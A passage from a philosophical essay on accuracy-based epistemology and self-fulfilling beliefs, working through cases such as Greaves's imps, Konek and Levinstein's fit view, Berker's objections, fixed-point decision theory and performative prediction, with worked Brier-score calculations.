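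On the causal version, she should believe her proof, because by the time she decides what to believe, he has already scrambled the files or left them alone, and her belief can't change which he did. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he expected you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists usually advise leaving the thousand, and causal decision theorists advise taking it.

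The causal version deals well with the guilt but less well with the files. Suppose Charlie starts with a credence of 0.2 that the files are scrambled. Since her beliefs can't affect the files, she should become certain that he is guilty and have a credence of 0.9 in each statement. But once she is certain of his guilt, she has strong evidence that he predicted her certainty and scrambled the files, so her credence in each statement should then be 0.5.

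Charlie's credences settle down after that, but Dean's may not in Arrogance. Dean is wondering whether he is arrogant, and thinks that people who suspect themselves of arrogance are less likely to be arrogant. Conditional on his having credence q that he is arrogant, his credence that he is arrogant is 1 − q. He thinks the suspicion is only a sign of humility and doesn't cause it. The evidential calculation is the same as in Promotion, so he should adopt 1/2. On the causal version, if he starts with a credence of 0.3, he should keep it, because his beliefs don't affect how arrogant he is. But once he takes account of having that credence, he has evidence that he is arrogant, and he should move to 0.7. Having a credence of 0.7 is evidence that he isn't arrogant, so he should then move back to 0.3.

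The practical counterpart is the Psychopath Button case, in which someone would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths but believes that only a psychopath would press it. Greaves found that a variant of the causal theory, in which agents keep reconsidering until they settle, handles most of her cases well. Under this variant, Dean settles on a credence of 1/2.

Greaves was also puzzled about which credences should provide the weights. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has a credence in rain that the decision doesn't change, but Charlie and Dean are choosing the credences themselves. If the weights come from what they believed a moment earlier, the theory is about how to change one's mind, and it can give foolish advice if the starting credences are foolish. If the weights come from the credences under assessment, the theory only tests whether a credence is best by its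 own weights, and in Leap both 0 and 1 pass. Carr points out another difficulty for the evidential version. Someone who is certain of her present credences assigns zero probability to having any others, so her credence in rain conditional on having others is usually undefined.

### The bribe in the garden

Charlie can resist believing in her colleague's innocence because her beliefs have no effect on the files. In Greaves's case Imps, that reason is unavailable because the agent's beliefs do affect the facts. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If q is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − q/2. If she fully believes what she sees (q = 1), each has an even chance of coming out. If she convinces herself that there is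 no child in front of her (q = 0), all ten are certain to come out.

For n children in the summerhouse, the best credence in each one's coming out is the actual chance, 1 − q/2. Emily's total expected inaccuracy is therefore

(1 − q)² + n(q/2)(1 − q/2) = 1 + ((n − 4)/4)(1 − (1 − q)²).

This total is n/4 at q = 1 and 1 at q = 0. With ten children, Emily's inaccuracy is 2.5 if she respects her evidence and 1 if she denies that the child in front of her is there. (Greaves counts inaccuracy as negative utility, so her figures are −2.5 and −1.) One complete mistake adds as much inaccuracy as four credences of 1/2, and with exactly four children every value of q gives the same total. With fewer than four, Emily does best to believe what she sees. With more than four, the total falls as q falls, so she does best to be certain that the visible child isn't there.

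The evidential and causal versions of the theory agree here because Emily's belief causes the children to come out. Greaves found no version that avoided the verdict, and took this as support for the idea that judging beliefs by their consequences doesn't fit our ordinary notion of epistemic rationality.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that Emily has miscounted. The total covers only eleven propositions, and her beliefs about those commit her to beliefs about many more. One of these is the claim that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If Emily accepts the bribe, this claim will be true, but she will be certain that it is false. Her beliefs about some other compound propositions will become more accurate. For example, she will go from credence 1/4 that the first two summerhouse children will both come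 out to being rightly certain of it.

To count everything, they consider complete descriptions of the garden, each of which specifies for all eleven children whether they are outside. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, of these. Joyce and Weatherson prove that whichever credences have the better Brier score over the complete descriptions also have the better score over all the propositions one can build from them. If Emily believes her eyes, she has credence 1/1,024 in each description that includes the visible child. One of these is true, so her total inaccuracy is

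(1,023/1,024)² + 1,023 × (1/1,024)² ≈ 0.999.

If she accepts the bribe, she is certain of a false description and gives no credence to the true one, so her total inaccuracy is 2. More children would not make her accept, because her total is always below 1 if she believes her eyes. The result also holds for proper scoring rules other than the Brier score that meet a few mild conditions, such as treating all true propositions alike.

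Joyce and Weatherson have an argument for counting this way that doesn't depend on the imps. Ankita forecasts one storm this week, with a 75 per cent chance of it coming on Wednesday and a 25 per cent chance of it coming on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan does better, with a total error of 1 against Ankita's 1.125. But the daily scores don't include a score for whether there would be a storm that week, which Ankita got right and Bojan got wrong.

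This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't remove the conflict with evidence even in Greaves's own case. The summerhouse children respond to every credence Emily might have, not just to 0 and 1. If she lowers her credence in the visible child from 1 to 1 − e and matches her other credences to the chances, the expected total over complete descriptions works out at

1 − (1 + e²)ⁿ(1 − 2e²)/2ⁿ.

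When there are more than two children, this is lower for small values of e than at e = 0. With ten children, the best credence in the visible child is about 0.4.

| Credence in the visible child | Expected total over 11 propositions | Expected total over 2,048 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.999 |

The gain is tiny, but someone who ranks credences by expected accuracy alone must still take it. By that standard, Emily should no longer deny that the child is there, but she should doubt it even while looking straight at the child.

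Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that their result covers only bribes that require certainty in a maximally specific falsehood. They also describe a smaller bribe. Ankita has credence 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another, both equal to the chances. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second will become certain. Assuming that the two propositions are independent and the chance of the first stays at 0.9, her expected inaccuracy over the four complete descriptions would fall from 0.59 to 0.18. Joyce and Weatherson suggest that it may not be possible to accept such a bribe, and that people's intuitions against it are weaker than in Emily's case. Both may be true, but neither is a reason to think that the bribe would make Ankita less accurate.

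Selim Berker objects to trade-offs of any size. He holds that whether a belief in one proposition is justified never depends on whether it leads to true beliefs in others. Joyce and Weatherson answer with a case where Bojan has credence 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. His total inaccuracy will be 0.52 whether or not it rains, and he could reduce it to 0.5 by raising both credences to 0.5. That would make one of the two less accurate for the sake of the total, so if Berker is right, Bojan can refuse. They think he obviously shouldn't. But his case differs from Emily's, because raising his credences doesn't affect the weather. One can let accuracy in one proposition compensate for inaccuracy in another and still object to a belief that becomes accurate by changing the facts.

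### Ordinary self-fulfilling beliefs

Richard Pettigrew accepts that Emily should take the bribe and tries to explain why this sounds wrong. Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* reports Pettigrew's explanation that people judge whether a belief is rational by checking whether it fits the evidence, because this is much easier than calculating expected accuracy. The two methods agree when beliefs don't affect the facts. Pettigrew thinks the shortcut is worth using because it fails only in bizarre cases like Imps, but that we shouldn't rely on the intuitions it gives us in those cases.

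Marxen replies that beliefs that affect the facts are not bizarre. In his main example, Painful Prep, a student called Sony has to take a course on mathematical proofs. The course will go well if he does some unpleasant preparation over the summer, and will be a nightmare if he doesn't. Sony can't make himself prepare for something when he is highly confident that it will go badly, and his record shows that he becomes this pessimistic half the time. It seems reasonable for him to have credence 0.5 that he will do badly, which gives him an inaccuracy of 0.25. But suppose that if he became certain of doing badly, there would be only a 2 per cent chance that he would prepare anyway. His expected inaccuracy would then be 0.02, so on the consequence view he is irrational to stay at 0.5.

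One complication, which Marxen doesn't discuss, is that the credence of 0.5 is reasonable only while Sony doesn't know whether he will turn pessimistic. If he could settle on 0.5 and be sure of staying there, he would prepare, and his evidence would then support a much lower credence in doing badly. Optimism might also be self-fulfilling for Sony, much as it is for Bob.

One of Marxen's cleaner examples is Friedrich, who knows that about 40 per cent of his working days are terrible. If he is certain that a day will be terrible, he gets depressed and it is. If he is certain that it won't be, there is still a significant chance that it will. Only the first certainty guarantees its own accuracy, so on the consequence view Friedrich should start every morning certain that the day will be terrible. Many cases are more ordinary. You may be unsure whether you will use your new toothbrush again,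 but if you became certain that you wouldn't, you would throw it away and be right.

Marxen uses an example to rule out the possibility that we object to these beliefs only because they are bad for the people who hold them. Someone thinks there is unlikely to be a very loud noise soon. If he were certain that there would be one, he would shout across the room to warn his partner, and the shout would be the noise. Being certain of the noise would do him almost no harm, but it still seems unreasonable.

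A self-fulfilling belief also leads to other beliefs. If Sony should be certain that he will do badly, he should be equally certain that his grades will suffer and his parents will be frustrated, since these are all very likely if he is certain of doing badly. Marxen calls this the spillover problem. In Imps, counting more propositions made the bribe less attractive, but here it increases the expected gain.

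Marxen concludes that if the consequence view were correct, checking beliefs against the evidence would go wrong too often to be a useful shortcut. Pettigrew could answer that people almost never become certain of things for these reasons, so the mistake seldom harms them. A more direct problem with his explanation is that the arithmetic in Sony's case takes one line. If people judged by fit with the evidence only because expected accuracy was hard to calculate, we would expect them to change their minds once they saw the calculation, and most apparently don't.

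James Joyce has proposed that a more accurate credence should count against your current one only if it would still look best once you held it. Under this rule, Emily need not take the full bribe, because once she had taken it she would do better to believe in the visible child again. The rule doesn't help Sony, because his certainty would still look accurate after he adopted it.

### Accuracy now and accuracy later

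If epistemic rationality meant doing whatever led to accurate beliefs, it would cover building particle colliders, and eating a sandwich when hunger made it hard to think. Greaves avoided this by defining her theory to cover only the adoption of credences. On that definition, the pianist makes an ordinary practical choice when she posts her recording to the examiner, however much she might learn from the reply. Greaves may be right about the word "epistemic", but the pianist can still forecast how accurate she would be after posting the recording, after practising or after talking herself up, and compare the three forecasts.

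Marxen's second problem avoids the restriction, because the only choice in it is what to believe. Tamara is a physicist with one chance to win a grant that would let her answer many of her research questions. The police have just given her compelling evidence that her son has committed a horrific crime. If she believes he did it, she will despair and miss the deadline, but if she can disbelieve it, she will probably get the grant.

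Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that her son did it, and that she could bring herself down to 0.05. Doing so would add 0.9², or 0.81, to her expected inaccuracy. Suppose also that she is certain to get the grant if she applies, and that it would take her from a credence of 0.5 to a well-founded 0.95 or 0.05 on each research question. Her expected inaccuracy on each question would then fall by 0.2025, from 0.25 to 0.0475. Four questions would exactly offset the inaccuracy added by deceiving herself about her son, and a fifth would make her expected inaccuracy lower overall. If one counted accuracy over time, a longer career with the answers would increase the gain.

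The usual versions of the consequence view avoid the implication that Tamara should deceive herself by scoring only the credences she would adopt now, not those she would have later as a result. Marxen compares this to a decision theory on which a man who wants to retire early should spend his savings on a month aboard a yacht. He asks why it should matter when Tamara achieves accuracy, if accuracy is the goal.

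Joyce and Weatherson answer that the rule they defend is to have, right now, the credences that best track the truth, not to bring about as much accuracy as possible. They distinguish credences that constitute being accurate from credences that cause it. Marxen objects that they don't explain how this fits with the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. The distinction also raises a problem about Bob, whose certainty that he will clear the chasm is accurate only because it causes him to clear it. If causing accuracy doesn't count in Tamara's favour, it isn't clear why it should count in Bob's, even though his gain in accuracy comes sooner and concerns the proposition he is certain of.

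Daniel Singer, by contrast, accepts the trade-offs. A review of his book in the BJPS Review of Books, *Daniel J Singer, Right Belief and True Belief*, discusses a case from Carrie Jenkins in which there is a cup of tea in front of you. If you believe the tea is there, a truth fairy will make nearly all your other beliefs false, now and in the future. If you disbelieve it, she will make nearly all of them true. Singer holds that belief is the correct attitude, because the tea is there, but that disbelief is the right one, because it produces the most accuracy overall. In Singer's terms, the pianist can rightly predict that she would be more accurate after talking herself into a credence of 0.9, without supposing that anything she has learned supports a credence above 0.6.

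## Judging a belief by its fit to the world as it stands

Singer gives two verdicts on the cup of tea, one for the belief that fits the world and one for the belief that would do most for accuracy. Konek and Levinstein also give two verdicts on Greaves's cases, but they think only the verdict about fit matters for epistemic rationality. In their view, Greaves fails to distinguish the act of adopting a credence, which is good if it has good effects, from the state of having that credence, which is good if it is close to the truth.

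### The shopping list and the detective

Their argument starts from a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The man has "butter" on his list but puts margarine in the basket. His mistake is in the shopping, so he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter", her mistake is in the record, and she should correct it by changing the word.

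Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Some explain it by how beliefs and desires behave, since a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it and a desire tends to persist. Konek and Levinstein follow Anscombe and explain it by what makes actions and beliefs good. Actions are good to the extent that they make the world satisfy our desires, and beliefs are good to the extent that they match the world. Suppose God's belief that there is light causes there to be light. The belief is then valuable because it is accurate, but having caused the light adds nothing to its value as a belief.

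A detective who wanted a perfect record could also get one by sneaking butter into the man's basket. That might be sensible if she cared only about the record's accuracy, but it would be a strange way to investigate what he was buying.

### Two formulas

As before, c stands for the agent's present credences and I for inaccuracy. Konek and Levinstein assess credences q with one of two sums over the worlds w, depending on whether they are assessing the state or the act:

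State: Σ c(w) · I(q, w)

Act: Σ c(w ‖ she adopts q) · I(q, w)

The double bar marks a supposition about what would happen. To find c(w ‖ she adopts q), the agent moves her credence in worlds where she doesn't adopt q to the most similar worlds where she does. The act formula is therefore the causal version of the consequence view. The state formula keeps her present weights, even if she knows that adopting q would change the facts. Because the two formulas use different weights, the pianist could score a credence of 0.9 at either 0.33 or 0.09.

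Konek and Levinstein derive both formulas from a single rule, which is to prefer whatever you estimate, by your present credences, to be most valuable. The value of a state at a world is just its accuracy there. The value of an act at a world is how desirable that world is, multiplied by how much the act helps to bring it about, which they measure with the ratio c(w ‖ act)/c(w). Talking herself up to 0.9 would raise the pianist's probability of passing from 0.6 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.5, and lower her probability of failing from 0.4 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.25. The expected inaccuracy of the act is then

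0.6 × 1.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

Her present weights cancel, leaving the usual causal calculation. This relates the two formulas neatly, but it can't settle the argument with the consequence view. Someone who thinks a belief deserves credit for making itself true could include the ratio in the value of states as well, and the same rule would then give the act formula for both. The case for leaving the ratio out depends on Anscombe's story.

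### Two verdicts on the bribe

Suppose that Emily, in the garden with ten children in the summerhouse, believes her eyes and gives each summerhouse child an even chance of coming out. The formulas disagree about the bribe:

| Emily's option | State formula | Act formula |
|---|---|---|
| Believe her eyes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept the bribe | 6 | 1 |

The 6 comes from keeping her present weights, under which the bribed state is completely wrong about the child on the grass and has an even chance of being completely wrong about each of the other ten. Emily can therefore accept that taking the bribe would make her more accurate while rating the resulting state much worse than her present one. Konek and Levinstein conclude that the bribe is the better act if accuracy is all she wants, and that she would be epistemically irrational once she had taken it. They compare her to someone with good evidence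 that his partner is cheating on him. He may have practical reasons to talk himself out of this belief, but it is still the rational one. Emily's case is unusual only because her practical goal is accuracy.

Unlike Joyce and Weatherson's defence of Emily, this verdict doesn't depend on how many propositions one counts. Her credences match the chances, so they have the best expected accuracy, calculated from those same credences, under every strictly proper scoring rule. This holds whether one scores eleven propositions or 2,048 complete descriptions. Even a slight doubt about the visible child would lower her expected accuracy.

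But the state formula alone doesn't show what is wrong with Emily's credences once she has taken the bribe. She now has credence 0 that there is a child on the grass and credence 1 that each of the others will come out, so her expected inaccuracy by her own credences is 0. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle, Deference to Chance. If someone's credences differ from what she knows the chances to be, her best estimate of a state's inaccuracy is the one calculated from the chances. They assume that Emily knows her own credences, and she can see the child, so she knows the chances and must estimate her inaccuracy at 1. She should prefer a state with credence 1 in all eleven children, because she must estimate its inaccuracy at 0. If she moved to that state, the chance of each summerhouse child coming out would fall to a half and her expected inaccuracy would rise to 5. Konek and Levinstein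 don't count this as an objection, because preferring a state is not the same as planning to adopt it.

The verdict that the bribed Emily is irrational relies heavily on Deference to Chance. Konek and Levinstein call an agent irrational if she prefers another state to her own, or if she ought to prefer one given her evidence, and only the second condition applies to Emily. They concede that Deference to Chance isn't fully general, since a different imp might reward her for false credences about the chances themselves. So on the fit view, a state of mind can be irrational even if the agent in it prefers no other, but only when she has some independent access to the facts. Emily has the child in front of her, but the pianist who retrains how she forms opinions may have nothing comparable to check her new opinions against.

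### Too permissive, and sometimes too strict

In Leap, where Bob's chance of clearing the chasm always equals his credence that he will, the fit view permits every credence. If his credence is 0.3, he expects it to have an inaccuracy of 0.21 and a credence of 0.9 to have an inaccuracy of 0.57, so he has no reason to wish he were more confident. The view also allows Carr's yoga student to stay at 0.5, as Carr thinks she should.

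The student would also pass Konek and Levinstein's test if she heard the teacher's claim and came away with a credence of 0.9. She would have failed to conditionalize, but her credence would match her chance. Her earlier credences rank 0.9 below the 0.5 she should have reached, but the test uses only the credences she has now. Konek and Levinstein are willing to call an act of belief irrational in a loose sense, based on the states it starts from and leads to, but in this case both states are rational. The detective with the butter would pass too, because her record is correct once the butter is in the basket.

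The fit view gives much the same result in Marxen's self-fulfilling cases. The man who thinks a loud noise is unlikely doesn't have to become certain that there will be one, which is a clear improvement on the consequence view. But if he did become nearly certain for no reason, and knew that he was about to shout a warning, his belief would not count as a mistake on the fit view. Explaining what went wrong requires a further rule about how credences should change over time.

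In Promotion, Alice's chance of getting the job falls as her confidence rises, and on the fit view her only rational credence is 1/2. Greaves thought this case was straightforward, but Konek and Levinstein find a conflict in it. By the act formula, Alice should adopt 1/2 whatever she now believes. But if her credence is 0.3, she knows that her chance is 0.7, so she would most prefer a credence of 0.7. That preference is a sign that 0.3 is the wrong credence, but she would be foolish to move to 0.7, because doing so would lower her chance to 0.3.

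In a more extreme version, the boss is sure to promote Alice if her credence is below 1/2 and sure not to otherwise, so every credence is irrational. Konek and Levinstein accept this, and argue that practical rationality can make impossible demands too. In their example, Betsy has two buttons that pay money into her bank account and can detect her preferences. If she prefers one button, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, the first pays $10 and the second pays nothing. Whatever she prefers, she ought to prefer something else, which they attribute to the way the world is rather than to a flaw in the theory.

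That seems a reasonable defence of the dilemma, but it leaves out that some of Betsy's and Alice's irrational options are much better for them than others. Betsy gets $50 if she has a preference and follows it, and at most $10 if she has none. Alice's inaccuracy is 0.25 if her credence in promotion is 1/2, and 1 if she is certain of promotion. A test that only identifies irrational states doesn't show which ones are better.

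### Accuracy left on the table

Konek and Levinstein present the rules of epistemic rationality as good means to accuracy. Yet on their account, Emily should stay in a state that she knows is less accurate over the eleven propositions than another she could adopt. Carr and others have asked how rules with this result can be good means to accuracy.

They answer with an analogy. Suppose you want to give your partner a birthday present that she will want. You could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks, or you could pay attention to her and buy what you think she already wants. The pill will probably produce the closer match, but paying attention is still a good way to get the right kind of match, where the present fits the desire. They say that epistemic rules are likewise a good way to get accuracy by fitting credences to the world.

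Marxen doubts that the restriction to "the right way" follows from their premises. He imagines a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. The new car will lose value as soon as the trader acquires it. How a car came to have its market value is not part of what makes it valuable, but a trader who ignored how acquiring a car changes its value would be bad at the job. Similarly, a belief's effects might matter to the pursuit of accuracy even if they are not what makes an accurate belief valuable.

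Konek and Levinstein can reply that acquiring a car is an act, and that their act formula already accounts for such effects. This reply preserves the distinction between acts and states but gives up part of the claim about means. If rational belief is a way of pursuing accuracy, Marxen is right that a believer should consider what her beliefs will cause. The fit view is easier to defend if accuracy is a standard for a state of mind, as it is for a map, rather than a goal that the state exists to achieve. Konek and Levinstein come close to this position when they describe the standpoint of a pure observer, who sees no particular value in influencing what she studies.

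The sock example also makes the case look simpler than it is. Your partner has desires before you go shopping, just as there is a child on the grass before Emily forms any opinion about it. But Bob's present chance of making the jump depends entirely on his confidence. Telling him to fit his credence to the world gives him no guidance, because his chance of success will match whatever credence he has.

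### Gains on one proposition and errors on another

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, takes the more radical position of rejecting any theory that starts with a list of valuable states of mind, such as true beliefs, and works out what people should believe from what promotes those states. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it lets a benefit to one person cancel out a harm to another and so ignores the separateness of persons. Berker thinks that theories that start from epistemic value similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. He says trade-offs between people are sometimes defensible, but there is "no wiggle room" when we assess individual beliefs.

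One of Berker's cases, which goes back to Roderick Firth, is about an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. He is too poor a liar to pretend to believe. If he came to believe in God, he would get the grant and make many discoveries, but the belief would still be unjustified. A theory can avoid approving of the belief by ignoring what beliefs cause, or by counting only present accuracy. Berker finds both moves ad hoc. Konek and Levinstein have a reason for making them, which is direction of fit, but Berker also argues that the moves don't go far enough, because even at a single moment one belief can be wrongly sacrificed for the accuracy of others.

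His example is a philosophical paradox consisting of three equally plausible propositions, exactly one of which is false. Someone tries to work out which one is false, gives up, and goes back to believing all three. Two of these beliefs are true and only one is false, so a theory that counts true and false beliefs may imply that holding all three is acceptable, although the person should obviously suspend judgment.

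With credences and the Brier score, this trade doesn't improve accuracy. Certainty in all three propositions has a total inaccuracy of 1, while a credence of 2/3 in each has a total of 2/3. When the weights are fixed, the penalty of (q − p)² applies to each proposition separately, so an error about one can't reduce the expected inaccuracy of another. Trades like Emily's improve expected accuracy only because changing one credence changes the weight on other propositions, and the state formula keeps those weights fixed. An agent who uses this formula will therefore never prefer a state with an error of this kind to her own, so Konek and Levinstein don't need Berker's principle as an extra assumption.

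Another of Berker's cases works like Imps. A man decides that a woman loves him by pulling petals off a daisy. He also knows his own mind very well, and whenever he forms a belief, he forms several more about that belief, then several about each of those, and so on. If he forms three about each belief and does this for three rounds, one baseless belief leads to 39 true ones. On the fit view he is still irrational, because his evidence supports a much lower credence that she loves him. If he lowered his credence, some of the 39 would no longer be true, but Konek and Levinstein treat this dependence the same way they treat the effect of Emily's belief on the children.

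Trade-offs return when the agent has to compare states that are all worse than her own. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in each of four others, and must choose one of two slanted newspapers, which will change her opinions without giving her any evidence. The first would lower the 0.9 to 0.3, adding 0.36 to her expected inaccuracy. The second would raise each of the four others to 0.9, adding 0.64. The first newspaper's effect is therefore less bad according to the state formula, which means that one large error is better than four smaller ones here. Berker can say that neither set of beliefs would be justified and that a theory of justification need not rank them, but the agent still has to choose a newspaper.

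People face the same problem when they choose between ways of forming beliefs. Berker uses it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone who believes of every number that it isn't prime will be right about 83 per cent of the time up to a thousand and 92 per cent of the time up to a million, but his belief that 7 isn't prime is hardly justified. *A defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2014) argues that reliabilism survives Berker's objections. Whichever side is right about justification, a pianist who trains herself to ignore praise will sometimes ignore a friend who is right. Berker's principle covers only individual beliefs, so it doesn't forbid the training or help her choose between two kinds of training.

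### Where to be and what to do

Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that their theory is about which belief states are rational, not about what to do. It guides action only indirectly, by ruling out acts that lead to irrational states. Emily should therefore believe what she sees and Alice should get to a credence of 1/2, but Bob can do as he likes. The pianist is nearly as free as Bob. She can post her recording, talk herself up or do nothing, and her resulting state will be rational by this theory as long as her credence matches what she then knows about her chances.

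To choose between these options she needs the act formula. Konek and Levinstein regard it as ordinary causal decision theory for someone who wants accuracy, a desire they consider as practical as wanting apple pie. They also give a good reason not to apply it to credences as such. Suppose Emily has two mental switches that would each put her in the bribed state. If she uses the first, the children respond as before and her expected inaccuracy is 1. If she uses the second, each child has an even chance of coming out, whatever she believes, and her expected inaccuracy is 6. The credences are the same in both cases, so how accurate she can expect to be depends on how she comes to have them.

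The state formula can't replace that forecast, even in ordinary cases. Suppose practice would raise the pianist's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.7, and her credence would rise with it. Calculated with her present weights, the expected inaccuracy of a credence of 0.7 is 0.01 higher than that of 0.6. That is the right penalty for believing 0.7 before she has practised, but it doesn't measure how accurate she would be afterwards.

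## Holding only beliefs that remain correct once held

A credence of 0.7 is wrong for the pianist before she practises and right once she has. On the fixed-point view, which generalises this observation, you should hold a credence only if it is still the right one given that you hold it. As on the consequence view, how a credence would affect the facts is relevant, but here those effects do not count in the credence's favour. They matter only because the credence has to match the facts it would produce.

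For a single proposition, b(q) is the credence that would be right for her if she had credence q. A credence q remains correct once she holds it if b(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point of b. If raising her credence to 0.9 would raise her chance of passing only to 0.8, then b(0.9) = 0.8, so 0.9 would not be correct once she held it.

### Reconsidering until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms in 1990 and Frank Arntzenius in 2008 developed a version of this idea for actions. They suggested that someone who is deciding what to do should treat her own leanings as evidence and keep deliberating until they stop changing. In the Psychopath Button case, suppose that pressing the button is worth 30 to a man if he isn't a psychopath and −70 if he is, because it would then kill him too. Not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 on the supposition that he presses and 0.1 on the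 supposition that he doesn't. If a is his credence that he will press, each round of deliberation has three steps:

1. He works out his credence that he is a psychopath, which is 0.1 + 0.8a. The expected value of pressing is then 30 − 100(0.1 + 0.8a), or 20 − 80a.
2. If pressing looks better than not pressing, he raises a slightly. If it looks worse, he lowers a slightly.
3. He treats the new value of a as evidence about what sort of person he is, updates his credence that he is a psychopath, and starts again.

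If he begins sure that he won't press, pressing looks worth 20, so he becomes more inclined to press. If he is 50 per cent sure that he will press, pressing looks worth −20, so he becomes less inclined. He settles at a = 0.25, where his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.3 and pressing looks exactly as good as not pressing.

Greaves's epistemic version replaces the act with a credence and the utility with accuracy. If Dean starts at 0.3 and adopts the recommended credence in full each time, his credence that he is arrogant alternates forever between 0.3 and 0.7. If he instead moves a tenth of the way towards each newly calculated recommendation, his credence rises to 0.34, 0.372 and 0.398, gradually approaching 1/2.

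Reconsidering doesn't help Emily refuse the bribe in the garden. Dean's verdict changes because he learns something about himself from his leanings, but Emily already knows how the children would respond to each credence she might have. The calculation still counts the effects of her credence, so it favours denying that the visible child is there each time she reconsiders. To refuse the bribe, she needs a rule that doesn't count those effects.

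### Beliefs as maps

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) requires an agent to hold only beliefs that remain correct once held. Abram Demski credits it to several people, including Scott Garrabrant, who named it. It starts from the idea of magic that works only for people who believe in it. An agent who begins with ordinary credences either happens to believe in the magic or doesn't, and she cannot choose which.

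FixDT therefore begins with a map b from complete sets of credences to complete sets of credences. If p is a set of credences, b(p) gives the probabilities the agent thinks would be correct if she held p. She must then choose a p that meets two conditions:

b(p) = p

Σ p(w) · U(w) is as high as any other fixed point would make it, where U(w) is how much she values world w.

When her beliefs don't affect the facts, b gives the same output whatever p is, so it has only one fixed point and she has nothing to choose. Ordinary actions can also fit this framework. If a robot's arm moves whenever the robot is confident that it will, "the arm will move" and "the arm will stay still" can both be fixed points, and choosing one of them is choosing an action. But Demski doubts that an agent could learn about every fixed point in this way.

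If there are finitely many worlds and b is continuous, b has at least one fixed point. For a single proposition, b(0) can't be below 0 and b(1) can't be above 1, so b(q) − q is at least zero at q = 0 and at most zero at q = 1. Because b is continuous, the difference must equal zero somewhere in [0, 1]. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any finite number of worlds. In the extreme version of Promotion, where Alice's boss promotes her only if her credence is below 1/2, b jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 1/2 and never equals q.

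Continuity doesn't limit how many fixed points there are. If b brings any two sets of credences closer together by at least some fixed proportion, it has only one fixed point.

The fixed points in three of Greaves's cases are easy to find. In Promotion, b(q) = 1 − q, so the only fixed point is 1/2. In Leap, b(q) = q, so every credence is a fixed point. In Imps, let q be Emily's credence in the visible child and r her credence that each of the ten others will come out. Then

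b(q, r) = (1, 1 − q/2).

The first entry is always 1, because the child is on the grass whatever Emily believes. The only fixed point is therefore q = 1 and r = 1/2. If she takes the bribe, her credences are 0 and 1, but b(0, 1) = (1, 1), so she should raise her credence that the child is on the grass to 1. Then b(1, 1) = (1, 1/2), so she should lower her credence in each of the other propositions to 1/2, which brings her to the fixed point. This verdict, like the fit view's, doesn't depend on how many propositions one counts.

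### When the only stable belief is the least accurate

Fixed points have a cost, which the pianist's audition can illustrate. Suppose that if her credence in passing is x, her chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.6x. Confidence helps her, but less than it helps Bob. The only solution of x = 0.2 + 0.6x is 0.5. At credence x, her expected inaccuracy is

0.2 + 0.2x − 0.2x²,

which is highest at 0.5.

| Credence | Chance of passing | Inaccuracy from uncertainty | Inaccuracy from mismatch | Total |
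|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.218 | 0.014 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

If she is certain of failing, she is wrong about her chance of success by 0.2, but the outcome is easier to predict, which lowers her expected inaccuracy by more than the error raises it. Correcting the error moves her credence in success from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.32 and 0.392, and raises her expected inaccuracy from 0.2 to 0.232, 0.244 and 0.248. Each correction would have made her more accurate if her chance had stayed the same.

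This doesn't show that she ought to believe she will fail. If she knows the formula and has credence 0, she also knows that her chance is 0.2, so she can see that her credence is wrong. She could keep it only by forgetting the formula or refusing to apply it. A credence of 0.5 is the only one she can keep while thinking clearly about her position.

The example does matter if she can do something that stops her from reconsidering. Suppose hypnosis would fix her credence at 1. She can predict that it would lower her expected inaccuracy from 0.25 to 0.2 and raise her chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.8. FixDT rules out choosing the resulting belief because it isn't a fixed point, but this gives her no reason to think that the forecast is mistaken. The fixed-point test is a good guide to what she should believe while she can still correct herself, but a poor guide to whether she should undergo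 hypnosis.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The same conflict arises in machine learning when people act on a model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

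Their framework includes a map from each possible model to the distribution of data that would result from using it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss on the data it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on those data. For a single credence and the Brier score, both definitions use the quantity

L(p, q) = b(p)(1 − q)² + (1 − b(p))q²,

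which is the expected inaccuracy of q when the facts respond to p. An optimal credence minimises L(q, q), so its effects count when it is compared with alternatives. A stable credence q is one that minimises L(q, r) over all r, so the comparison keeps the facts it produces fixed. The optimal credence is what the consequence view recommends, and the stable credences are the fixed points.

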